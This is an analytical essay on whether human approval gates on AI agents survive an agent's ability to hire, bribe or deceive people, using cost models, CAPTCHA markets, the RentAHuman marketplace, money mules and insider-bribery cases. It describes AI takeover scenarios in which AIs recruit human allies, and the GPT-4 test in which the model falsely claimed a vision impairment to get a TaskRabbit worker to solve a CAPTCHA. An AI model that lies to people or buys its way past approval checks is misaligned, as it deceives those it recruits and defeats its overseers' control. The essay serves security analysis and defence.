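# Whether human approval gates still protect anything when an AI can recruit people

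## What an approval gate is, and when the ability to buy a human defeats it

An approval gate is a step in a process that cannot proceed until a human does something, such as approve, sign or prove identity. The approver is the person whose approval the gate requires. Banks, hospitals and software companies used approval gates on their own staff long before they had AI. Gates are now also a common safeguard on AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks and can browse the web, write code, send messages or spend money. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?* (Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, 2026), an article from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, advises companies to back up an agent's written instructions with approval gates, permissions, monitoring and logging. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of over forty government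 policies that require humans to oversee algorithmic decisions or take part in them.

An agent that cannot approve its own payment can still look for a person who will. Here the recruiter is whoever seeks a human's help to pass the gate, either an AI agent or a person using one, and a recruited human is a person who gives that help because of payment, persuasion or deception. On one view, approval gates are worthless because a capable agent can hire, bribe or persuade somebody to take the step for it. The usual reply is that recruited humans cost money, take time, leave traces, risk punishment and sometimes report the offer. Both sides may well have their facts right, in which case they disagree mostly about how much money, time and risk recruitment involves.

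### A bank transfer and a code merge

A company might let an agent prepare its supplier payments. The agent fills in the amount and the account number, but no money moves until a finance employee confirms the transfer. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, discusses a similar case in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a column in The Business Times. Pan writes that a large transfer to a new counterparty may warrant human judgement, while assembling documents under tight permissions may not. Being selective can also save money. Pan quotes a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

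*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes how such a gate works. The software pauses before the action and sends a reviewer a request, along with the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences. It logs who decided and when. If nobody answers within a set time, the software sends the request to someone else or falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the operation. AWS recommends stricter checks for financial transactions than for minor changes. These can include approval by two or more people (multi-party approval) or confirmation through a channel the requester does not control (out-of-band verification).

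The software example is the code merge, in which a team adds a proposed change to the shared copy of a program. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes the usual sequence in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025). A version control system records every change, automated tests run, an experienced developer reviews the proposal and can reject it, and the new version goes out gradually, perhaps to one per cent of users at first. Only the developer's decision is an approval gate. Discovering a mistake late is more useful with a merge than with a payment, because a team can quickly roll back a bad merge, whereas a company that has wired money to a stranger may never recover it.

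Some approval gates fail even when nobody has recruited the approver. While testing Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, Lee found that the permission requests were often hard to understand and soon became annoying, and started granting blanket approval for many common commands. AWS warns about the same problem, which it calls rubber-stamp approvals. An AI doesn't need to bribe someone who would approve its request anyway, so the recruitment argument matters only for gates where the approver would otherwise have refused.

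Correcting errors is only one of the jobs that a human in such a process can do. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role, including accountability and friction. A bribed approver corrects no errors, but finding and paying one takes effort and money, which is a form of friction even when the bribe works.

### Which human the gate needs

Some gates let any human through, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep software out. Millions of people can pass an account-opening check that asks for valid identity papers. Other gates need a particular authorised person. A transfer needs someone with signing power over that account, and a code merge needs a developer with approval rights over that code. Such a person is normally an insider, someone who already has access or authority inside the organisation the gate protects.

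A recruiter's odds depend heavily on how many people qualify to give the approval. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred would agree to an improper request, and that people answer independently. A recruiter who can ask 500 strangers has a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one will agree. If only three people hold the authority, the chance is about 3 per cent, and every refusal leaves an insider who knows about the offer.

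An identity check can make an open gate require a particular person, but only if it ties that person to the act. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* (2026), a column prompted partly by the software company Oracle's plans for biometric checks on sensitive agent operations, Gleb Tsipursky points out that a face scan establishes who is present but not what that person agreed to. He imagines an employee who approves a purchase of machinery, after which the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. The employee's face still matches, even though the order has changed. Tsipursky's remedy is to bind each approval to the exact transaction on the screen and void it if the terms change. Without that, a recruiter only needs to get the authorised person to show up. Chandrasekhar and colleagues make a related distinction between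 system access and authority, since an agent may hold credentials that let it send a payment without having the authority to send it. An approval gate is one place where a company can enforce that distinction.

Recruiters can obtain the act by hiring, bribing or deceiving someone. Hiring means paying for something the person is free to do, such as solving a puzzle or making a phone call. Bribing means paying an insider to break a duty. Deceiving means making a false account look true, so that an honest approver believes the transfer is proper and approves it. Roughly speaking, hiring is cheap and carries little risk, bribery is expensive and dangerous, and deception requires no payment but takes more preparation.

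Hiring and deceiving are hard to separate in practice, because a hired worker may also be deceived. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 job postings on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for small tasks. The median price was $25 per worker. Workers see a description of the task but not its purpose, and they can't tell who is paying. The poster-type field read "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that had arrived through channels meant for software.

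### The argument and the reply

Set out as premises, the case against approval gates is short:

1. Every gate rests on a human act.
2. For any such act, some human will perform it for a price or a reason.
3. A capable agent can supply the price or the reason.

These points imply that a capable agent can get through any gate, and it is then easy to conclude that gates are worthless.

Published versions of this idea tend to appear in larger discussions of AI takeover. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers how AI systems coordinating to overthrow humanity might secure computers that nobody could switch off. One possibility he gives is that they "might recruit human allies" through manipulation, deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies would rent servers and acquire property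 in their own names, so that on paper everything belonged to a human. This is the mechanism in the premises, in which an AI meets a requirement for a human signature by recruiting someone to sign, although Karnofsky was not writing about approval steps inside a company.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point more briefly in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could get outside help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking", and compare this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. As evidence that people will take an AI's side, they cite the users who demanded the return of the model behind ChatGPT after its maker, OpenAI, switched it off, though they say the model had only flattered those users by reflex. This is decent evidence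 that many people can become attached to a chatbot, but weaker evidence for the second premise, because asking a company to restore a product is very different from breaking a duty to one's employer.

The third premise also has independent support. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent with card details and access to a labour-hire platform has an advantage over a chatbot because it can pay people for services, and can still fall back on persuasion. Mehta and Deshkumar say the question for security planners has moved from what AI agents can do to what they can pay a human to do. A reader commenting on Lee's article writes that requiring human approval works only if the AI cannot persuade humans to approve its plans, for instance by producing plans that are very reliably good.

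Lee states the other side well. Employers have always had to delegate work to people who might put their own interests first, and they have developed what Lee calls a rich menu of techniques for supervising them. None of these is free or flawless, but they work well enough that most people are comfortable hiring others. Important decisions are proposed and reviewed before anyone carries them out, and people who approve a bad one often face serious financial, professional and legal consequences. On this view, the controls that contain a crooked manager should also contain an AI agent with a hidden agenda. Lee acknowledges one assumption, a disbelief in superintelligence and in any sudden takeoff of AI ability, and the commenter replies that the argument fails without it.

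The reply is also consistent with all three premises, since they already held for ordinary security before AI agents existed. Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, observed that the security of PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, might rest on the assumption that nobody could successfully bribe its programmers, yet people went on using it. Nearly every lock, vault and payment system involves someone a rich enough enemy could buy.

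The second premise also has a weakness. "Some human will do it" is close to certain when any human qualifies, but much less so when the gate requires one of three named people. An advocate could reply that everyone has a price, which may be true, but then it matters how high the price is. The last step, from "an agent can buy its way through" to "worthless", also depends on an unstated premise that buying is cheap relative to what lies behind the gate.

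### When buying an approval pays

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks a goal into the alternative ways of reaching it and puts a cost on each. In Schneier's example, the goal is opening a safe, and the cheapest attack is bribing the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the contents are worth only $100,000, the owner need worry only about attacks that cost less than that. The owner can also pay the keeper of the combination more, so that a bribe takes $80,000. The cheapest attack is then hiring thugs to make threats, which Schneier supposes costs $60,000. The higher wage has tripled the cost of opening the safe, but raising it further would add no protection until the owner also defended against threats.

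A more general condition adds the chance of failure and the chance of getting caught. Let V be the recruiter's gain if the gate opens, s the chance that the attempt succeeds, b the payment, and c the cost of searching for people and handling them. Let d be the chance of exposure, which is discovery of the attempt by someone able to stop or punish it, and L the recruiter's loss if that happens. On average, an attempt pays when

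s·V > b + c + d·L

Dividing by s gives the break-even value, the gain below which recruiting a human costs more than it is expected to return:

break-even value = (b + c + d·L) / s

This is a simplified form of a formula with a history in security engineering. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (2006), treat an attack as a gamble whose expected outcome is

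−Costs + p·(Gains − π) − (1 − p)·π⁻

where p is the chance of success, π the average penalty after a successful attack and π⁻ the average penalty after a failed one. Each average penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty itself. If the chance and the penalty are the same whether or not the attack works, the two penalty terms add up to a single d·L, whatever the value of p. Split the costs into b and c, and the condition above is what remains. Buldas and colleagues call an attack unlikely when the expected outcome is below zero.

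They applied the method to a software company whose competitor wants to steal its code, which they valued at $6 million. They assumed that about one person in ten would take a $1 million bribe and that a bribed programmer would get the code out nine times in ten. On these figures, bribery loses the competitor $561,000 on average, and the code would have to be worth about $12.2 million for the bribe to break even. But sending a robber to take the code had an expected profit of $2,489,000, so the company was still in danger. The authors say that none of these numbers comes from rigorous study; they are expert guesses, which the authors altered to protect a real client. The example still shows that a gate can hold even when its keeper can be bribed, if the recruiter weighs the cost against the expected gain. It also shows that a high bribe price protects little when there is a cheaper way around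 the gate.

A worked case with smaller sums, using assumed figures throughout, is closer to the bank transfer. The recruiter has a 30 per cent chance of success (s = 0.3), pays $5,000 (b), spends $2,000 on search and handling (c), faces a 40 per cent chance of exposure (d = 0.4) and would lose $50,000 if exposed (L). The expected loss from exposure is 0.4 × $50,000, or $20,000, which brings the total expected cost to $27,000. Dividing that by 0.3 gives a break-even value of $90,000. This recruiter has no reason to try if the most that the approver can release is $50,000, but the gate does not deter it if the limit is $5 million.

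| Assumed case | Break-even value |
|---|---|
| As above | $90,000 |
| Payment doubled to $10,000 | about $106,700 |
| Chance of exposure doubled to 0.8 | about $156,700 |
| Chance of success halved to 0.15 | $180,000 |
| Exposure costs the recruiter nothing (L = 0) | about $23,300 |

The payment matters least here. Doubling it moves the break-even value by less than a fifth. The chance of success matters most because it divides everything else. Buldas and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared two security packages for their software company. Halving the robber's chance of breaking in turned the competitor's scheme from an expected profit of $319,000 into an expected loss of $896,000. Doubling the robber's chance of getting caught still left an expected profit of $219,000.

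The formula assumes that the recruiter pays in advance and loses the money if the attempt fails. If the recruiter pays only on success, the break-even value falls from $90,000 to about $78,300. V, the recruiter's gain, should include every payment the bribe secures. A finance employee who has taken one bribe may approve ten transfers of $20,000, which makes V $200,000. A cap on each payment therefore does little without a cap on the total one approver can release over a month or a year.

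A gate still offers some protection after buying approval becomes worthwhile. In the assumed case, each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, so seven in ten still fail. But if the attempts are independent, a recruiter who can make five will succeed at least once about 83 per cent of the time. Whether a recruiter can make five depends largely on what happens to it if it is exposed.

### A recruiter with little to lose

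In the assumed case, most of the protection comes from the $20,000 of expected loss on exposure. That figure assumes the recruiter has something to lose, and human criminals differ in how much they will risk. Schneier notes that organised crime includes people willing to go to jail and that terrorists may be willing to die, while bored graduate students will usually not risk a crime such as bribery. An AI agent may be among the hardest to deter, because it has no body to imprison and no career to ruin. Lee describes it as a convenience of sandboxed agents that a user who dislikes the results can "just delete that copy of the agent" and try again. This helps the defender, but the threat of deletion might do little to deter the agent. An agent loses almost nothing when one copy is deleted if its only goal is to finish the present task or if other copies will pursue the same goal.

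The payment may not deter the agent either. An agent with a company card spends the company's money, and the card's limit constrains it. For such an agent, a hard spending cap takes the place of b in the formula.

There is reason to think L is sometimes large, even for an AI. If a person is behind the agent, that person can go to prison. In the clearest abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar observed, a human supplied the intent and software did the posting. An AI with long-range aims would also have a great deal at stake. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs hostile to humanity mostly behave well while they wait for a good opportunity, because humans who discovered the plan could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are. Such an AI would have more to lose from exposure than an embezzler does. But it would also value success enormously, perhaps more than any sum of money could express,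 so a large L is only partly reassuring. Buldas and colleagues, who measure everything in money, concede that terrorism fits their model badly for much the same reason.

The threat of punishment doesn't deter an agent with a narrow task and no stake in what happens afterwards, so the break-even value in the example drops from $90,000 to about $23,300 for such an agent. The human it recruits still has a job and perhaps liberty to lose, and will want payment for that risk, which raises b and restores some of the deterrent.

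Exposure can then help only by stopping the action, which depends on timing. If the 30 per cent is the chance of success when nobody intervenes, and e is the chance that someone discovers the attempt early enough to block it, the true chance of success is 0.3 × (1 − e). With L at zero and the same $7,000 of costs, a 40 per cent chance of timely discovery raises the break-even value from $23,300 to about $38,900, and a 90 per cent chance raises it to about $233,300. Discovery after the money has gone leaves it at $23,300, even if an auditor finds every bought approval within a month. Later discovery can still help with the code merge, because a reviewer who spots the bad change on the second day can often undo it before most users have received it.

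## Hiring strangers to pass checks that any person can pass

Some gates, such as a CAPTCHA, a code sent by phone or an account-opening check, accept almost anyone. A refusal then does the recruiter little harm, because the stranger who refuses has no tie to the organisation behind the gate. The break-even condition therefore depends mostly on the price of the help and the effort of arranging it, and for some of these gates both are tiny. Bank fraud has also long relied on ordinary people who open or lend accounts, and these people seem to be harder to get than passwords.

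### What a solved CAPTCHA costs

People were selling CAPTCHA solutions well before AI agents existed. The customer's software sends the puzzle to a service, which passes it to a worker, who types the answer. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought solutions from eight of these services and signed up as workers on two of the sites that supply them. They sent each service a puzzle every five minutes for about five months. The median response time was 14 seconds, and at all but one of the services 86 to 89 per cent of the answers were correct.

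Workers could earn $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007. By 2010 some accepted 50 cents, as employers shifted their recruiting from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand.

At the bottom of that range, hiring a person to pass a check costs a tenth of a cent. In 2012, the journalist Brian Krebs concluded on his blog, Krebs on Security, that CAPTCHAs would remain an ineffective way to prevent automated account creation as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Motoyama and colleagues start from the same prices but reach a milder conclusion. They treat a CAPTCHA as an economic barrier that in effect adds a charge to every pass, and they work out who can afford it.

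Their example is a spammer who needs webmail accounts. An earlier study estimated the revenue from pharmaceutical spam at roughly $0.00001 per message, so an account that costs $0.001 to open pays for itself after about 100 messages. If the provider closes each account after 50, the spammer loses half the fee on each one. They warn that the revenue figure comes from a single study of a different kind of spam, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact number.

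A price of a dollar per thousand passes still deters anyone who gains less than a tenth of a cent from each one. Spam comments on an obscure blog may well earn less than that. The attackers who remain tend to be efficient. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that five to ten of its thousands of customers generated 75 per cent of the traffic.

The same price does not deter a recruiter who needs to pass only one check. The services generally sold solutions in packages of at least 1,000, so the recruiter would pay about a dollar even to use just one. Some services also required new customers to find an invitation code or take a phone call, which was probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

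In 2010, paying people to solve CAPTCHAs was cheaper than using software. By one estimate, a $10,000 program that got 30 per cent of puzzles right would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than paying people 50 cents per thousand solved, and websites changed their puzzles long before that. Software can now solve some kinds of CAPTCHA with a high success rate, so the recruiter doesn't need a human for those.

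One of the researchers' experiments, designed to find out where the workers lived, also shows what happens when fewer people can pass a check. They wrote puzzles that asked workers to read number words in one of 21 languages and type the digits. Workers got 39 per cent of the English puzzles right, averaged across six services, but only about 3 per cent of the Korean and Arabic ones. Every correct answer in Korean or Arabic came from the most expensive service, which charged $20 per thousand. One solving service used a language test itself, making visitors type the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic. A website open to the whole world can't easily do this without locking out its own users, and the researchers call it an open problem whether a general version is possible.

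New kinds of puzzles helped websites less. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA on one of its sites that asked people to pick out the cats in a set of pet photographs. Within about five weeks, one service was selling solutions at $4 per thousand, twice its usual price, and getting 46.5 per cent of them right.

The best-known case of an AI hiring a human also involved a CAPTCHA. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, testers from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had the model seek help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A human tester helped the model use the website, so it was not acting alone. The test was an early sign that a model would lie to get a person's help, but it showed little about CAPTCHAs,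 because the solving services had already sold the same help for years without asking who their customers were.

### Phone numbers are scarcer than eyesight

One worker can solve thousands of CAPTCHAs, but most people have only one or two phone numbers. Text-message checks are therefore harder to pass in bulk, even though nearly everyone can pass one once. Motoyama and colleagues report anecdotally that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, became hard to find at any price after Google began using these checks on suspicious sign-ups.

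Google required a phone check by text only after someone had solved a CAPTCHA and then crossed a threshold, such as repeated sign-ups from the same internet address. The authors think this order makes sense because phone checks cost the website more than CAPTCHAs and annoy honest users more. Ideally, the phone check comes just before an attacker who has paid only for CAPTCHAs breaks even.

The trade continued despite the shortage. A later study that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found merchants selling Twitter accounts that had already passed a phone check. Those merchants had registered 10 to 20 per cent of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, and they took in between $127,000 and $459,000 over ten months. The phone check was a real improvement for the website, because accounts that had been free now had to be made and sold, but a determined buyer could still get them.

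### The first two weeks of RentAHuman

A CAPTCHA service sells human labor for one small task. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents can hire people, does much the same for almost any task, including those that require going somewhere in person. Attackers used to look for accomplices on hidden forums or through personal contacts. On RentAHuman, they can search for people, post a job and pay through an ordinary programming interface.

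On 20 February 2026 the two researchers downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings, which covered about two weeks of posting, and sorted them by how each had reached the site. People using the web page posted 204. Another 52 came through the programming interface, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. The researchers call these last two groups, 99 listings or 32.7 per cent of the total, programmatic.

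A job posted through a programming interface did not necessarily come from an autonomous agent. A person can use the interface directly or tell an agent exactly what to post. An agent's post could also be mistaken for a person's, because software can operate a web browser.

The timing of the posts is better evidence of automation. The busiest account on the agent channel posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings gave workers an address for their results that works only for a program on the poster's own machine. Software probably did much of the posting, but this evidence doesn't establish who wanted the job done.

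Each researcher independently judged which listings looked like abuse, and together they sorted them into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for somebody else's use | 8 | $13 |
| Standing in for another person at work or in interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
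| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 |

The study's headline median of $25 per worker covers all the listings, including harmless ones. Some entries in the table also look fairly innocent. Seven of the reconnaissance listings came from an automated system that had workers telephone a public library, and the researchers also classed a request to deliver a cold drink to someone in Barcelona as reconnaissance. They were cautious because a worker asked to find out opening hours can't tell what the answer is for. That is fair, but it means the table counts tasks that could serve an attack as well as some that clearly would.

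These listings also show only that work was offered, not that anyone did it. The 303 listings advertised 12,049 places for workers. According to a table in the paper, posters had filled only about 0.8 per cent of them, but the text mentions 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 per cent. The totals for applications also disagree, with 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. On any of these figures, few of the many applicants were hired. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded nobody in the job.

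One of the researchers tried the site as a worker, taking a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect that some posters collect the work at the application stage and then disappear, though they accept that a new marketplace with little business could produce similar numbers. Either way, the study is decent evidence that strangers will apply for dubious work, but weak evidence of how reliably they carry it out.

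Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules to flag signs such as requests to create accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the platform, and large numbers of places at very low pay. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which were abusive by the researchers' own labels. The rule about many low-paid places flagged the most listings, 35, including the one false positive.

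The rules probably work less well than that result suggests. The researchers wrote them after reading the same 303 listings they tested them on, and they added two borderline listings to the abuse count only after the rules had caught them. The six classes in the table add up to 35 listings, not 51, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also say that a careful poster could reword a request or split a large job into small ones. Still, anyone recruiting through a marketplace has to write down what they want before a stranger can apply, which gives the platform an easy opportunity to refuse.

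### The platform since then

The number of profiles on RentAHuman has grown. Its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde réel* puts the number above 800,000 but points out that it doesn't show how many people have earned anything. The platform adds 18 per cent to the client's bill, so a $25 task costs $29.50.

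RentAHuman's published revenue is small for its number of users, at four cents per user per month. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a company profile on the start-up investor's site, reports that the founder reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch.

For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected a larger set of 981 listings on 31 May 2026. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no work left 779 tasks. The site's data labelled the poster as human for 676 tasks and as an agent or bot for 72, and those 72 came from only 20 display names. Nobody has verified the labels. In the February data, the same field read "human" even on listings that came through the agent channel, so 72 could be far too low.

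Posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. YeckehZaare collected no data on who did the work or got paid, so it's still unclear how often the jobs that agents post get finished.

The May listings show what a recruiter has to ask of people it can't see. In about 37 per cent of them the recruiter wanted a photograph as proof, in 31 per cent it wanted something that identified the worker, and in 24 per cent it required the worker to use or verify an account on another service. The coding didn't separate proof of the work from the work itself, so some of the identity requests may have been the job itself. Either way, a recruiter that collects photographs and names from strangers creates records that somebody else may later find.

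This new trade is also concentrated on one site, RentAHuman. YeckehZaare searched two similar marketplaces and found one listing on the first and none on the second. Screening at RentAHuman would therefore reach most of the jobs on sites built for agents, but not those on older freelance sites. Mehta and Deshkumar cite studies in which about 30 per cent of the jobs on one of them, Freelancer.com, involved abuse such as account creation and CAPTCHA solving.

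### Why bank fraud runs short of people

Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argued that the number of money mules, people willing to receive stolen money and pass it on, limits bank fraud. If strangers are this easy to hire, the limit ought to be the supply of stolen passwords instead.

Their argument starts from a US consumer protection, Regulation E, which caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer at $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. The bank covers the rest. If anyone with a password could send money from an account irreversibly and untraceably, a dishonest customer could move their own savings to a second account, report a theft and have the bank reimburse them. Banks could not survive that for long, so they must have made such transfers difficult. It follows that when a thief moves money using only a stolen password, the bank can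 usually trace the transfer and reverse it.

A thief can use a mule to move stolen money out of a victim's bank account. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives an example in which the thief sends $9,000 from the account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 abroad through a service such as Western Union, which requires the mule to show identity papers in person and sign for the transfer. When the victim complains, the bank restores the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule. The thief still has the $8,100, and the mule, who often thought the job was genuine, bears the loss.

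The paper gives several signs that mules are scarce. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year, while Krebs had reported that most mules handle only one transfer. Cisco had estimated that stolen credentials might outnumber mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1. Criminals also offered stolen credentials for 5 per cent or less of the money in the accounts, a price that would be odd if emptying an account were easy.

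The low prices are the weakest of these signs. In earlier work the same two authors had attributed them to sellers who cheat buyers, and in the 2011 paper they note that no one had published an observation of a sale. Like job offers on RentAHuman, prices advertised on a criminal forum don't show that anyone completed a deal.

There is firmer evidence that transfers can be undone. The 2011 paper lists five thefts from businesses and a charity, totalling about $5 million, of which banks blocked or recovered about $4 million. These cases reached a journalist, so the proportion may not be typical. The earlier paper reports that PayPal drew 40 per cent of phishing sites in 2007, while the four largest US investment firms together drew less than 1 per cent of attacks, although they held far more money. Fidelity, one of the four, asked customers for only a username and password, while PayPal offered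 a stronger login to those who wanted it. The paper's explanation is that PayPal existed to let strangers pay each other, whereas money rarely left a Fidelity account.

A thief could try to do without mules by opening accounts under false names. But Florêncio and Herley say that US banks required a government identity document, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch with cameras, and that most also checked a shared database of past trouble. Forged papers might get someone past these checks, but the bank soon freezes an account that receives stolen money. If each account survives five transfers, a thief with 1,000 stolen passwords needs 200 accounts. Some gangs still used this method, and SecurityWeek describes accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas and opened accounts with fake passports.

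In *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff (2012) recounts Krebs's objection to the 2010 paper, which was that the main victims are small and mid-sized businesses that have to bear their own losses. The later paper accepts that small businesses make better targets but replies that there are far fewer of them. If thieves robbed 1 per cent of them each year and took $10,000 from each, the total would be $125 million. The objection matters a good deal for who bears the losses, but it does less to weaken the claim that mules are scarce, since a thief who robs a business needs mules too.

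Faster payments are a bigger problem for the argument, because a bank's power to reverse a transfer helps much less when the money can move on within minutes. In *Exposing a Syndicate*, the South African journalist Joel Cedras describes deliberately falling for a job scam to see how it worked. The scammers gave Cedras the details of a personal bank account, apparently a mule's, and insisted on an instant transfer so that the money would clear at once. Cedras lost almost R4,000, and neither the bank nor the police helped. This is one case, and it differs from a theft with a stolen password because Cedras authorised the payments.

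AI recruiters could also make mules easier to find. An agent can answer thousands of applicants at once, and one of the February listings on RentAHuman drew 35 applications by offering $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. Mules were probably scarce both because recruiting them took a criminal's time and because banks closed each account after one or a few bad transfers. Florêncio and Herley's evidence fits both explanations. AI may remove the first cause, but because of the second, better recruiting helps only until the accounts are used up.

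### Which of these gates hold

A CAPTCHA is nearly worthless as an approval gate on an AI agent. It still discourages abuse that requires thousands of low-value passes, but an agent trying to get around a safeguard usually needs only one valuable pass.

A phone check does better against bulk abuse. On RentAHuman, listings for new e-mail accounts with a linked phone service offered $12 to $15 each. At $12 an account, the spammer who could break even after 100 messages would need to send 1.2 million to do so. This comparison is rough because it uses a listed price from 2026 and a revenue estimate from before 2010, but the gap is wide enough to allow for large errors. However, $12 would not stop an agent that wants a single account for a plan worth $1,000.

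Account opening at a bank can protect much better, mostly because the bank can still stop transfers after the account is open. Suppose a transfer earns the thief $8,100 if it goes through and nothing if the bank stops it. The mule's commission comes out of the stolen money, so the thief only has to spend money on finding and instructing the mule. If the bank stops four transfers in five, an attempt brings in $1,620 on average, and recruiting is profitable whenever finding and instructing a mule costs less than that. If the bank stops 99 in 100, the average falls to $81. Stricter identity checks make mules more expensive to find, while faster detection reduces how much the thief can expect to make from each one. Faster detection works equally well whether a person or an AI did the recruiting.

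An organisation that has to keep a gate open to the public can copy this. It can limit how many times one verified person may pass, restrict what a new account can do, and withhold anything valuable until it has had time to review the account's activity. These measures don't help when the harm is done as soon as the gate opens, as with an instant payment abroad or the release of confidential data. In those cases, a check that any stranger can pass does little more than make the AI pay a stranger to pass it.

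## Bribing the person who holds the authority

Only a few people have the authority to approve a particular action, and unlike the strangers on RentAHuman, they could lose their jobs for taking a bribe. Each offer also reveals part of the plan, and an insider who refuses knows where to report it.

A small calculation shows how much giving away the plan can matter. Suppose a recruiter approaches insiders one at a time until somebody accepts or somebody reports the offer. Let a be the chance that an insider accepts, and r the chance that one who refuses also reports it. If there are enough insiders to keep asking, the chance of an acceptance before a report is

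a / (a + (1 − a)·r)

With a at 1 per cent and r at 30 per cent, both assumed figures, this comes to about 3 per cent. If only 5 per cent of those who refuse report the offer, it rises to about 17 per cent. An organisation can lower this figure considerably by making reports more likely, even if it can't make its staff more honest.

Recruiters can approach insiders in ways that are less likely to expose them. Help Net Security's *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (2026) summarises a study by Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums. Of the 85 underground records Intel 471 analysed, 45 concerned recruitment. Some recruiters worked through brokers and paid referral fees, and some cultivated a relationship before asking for anything. In another 15 records, people claimed that they already had inside access or could supply it. A recruiter who answers one of these people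 doesn't have to make an offer to an honest employee. An insider who has accepted can also approach colleagues, and probably knows better than the recruiter which of them will say yes.

### Paying AT&T staff to use their own authority

The closest documented case to buying an approval began in 2012 at an AT&T call centre in Bothell, Washington. AT&T sold phones at a discount or on instalments and locked them to its network, but staff could unlock a phone for a customer who qualified. Muhammad Fahd paid staff to unlock phones for customers who didn't qualify, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. Fahd contacted the first employee through Facebook under a false name, offered significant sums of money, and asked the employee to recruit others.

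In the spring of 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system, which made it harder for the bribed employees to unlock phones. Fahd then had them install malicious software that let him unlock phones himself from Pakistan. AT&T had improved the approval step, but the bribed employees also had access to the computers behind it. A bribed insider often has other access to sell besides the approval the recruiter first wanted.

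AT&T calculated that the scheme unlocked 1,900,033 phones and cost it about $201.5 million in payments that customers never completed. Fahd paid the staff more than $1 million, according to The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. The bribes came to a little over 50 cents a phone, while AT&T lost an average of about $106 a phone. Prosecutors indicted Fahd in 2017, and a judge later sentenced him to 12 years, noting that he had continued even after learning of the investigation.

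### Coinbase and TaskUs

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, used outside firms to answer customers' questions. One of them, the Texas company TaskUs, had supplied it with support agents since 2017, many of them in Indore, India. These agents could look up customer records. TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, according to one person familiar with their wages cited in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025).

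Both companies accept that criminals recruited support agents to take those records. Most of the detail comes from a complaint against TaskUs, filed on behalf of Coinbase customers and amended in September 2025. No court has tested its allegations at trial. According to Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, the complaint alleges that one employee in Indore began stealing data in September 2024. The hackers allegedly paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, and the employee allegedly took as many as 200 photographs on some days. The complaint also alleges that the employee's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers, that the employee and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and operations managers were complicit.

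TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit" and says it found only two employees who stole data. It laid off 226 people at the Indore centre in January 2025. The complaint, citing a former employee, says it did so because it couldn't work out who was involved. TaskUs has alleged, without giving details, that some of Coinbase's own employees took part.

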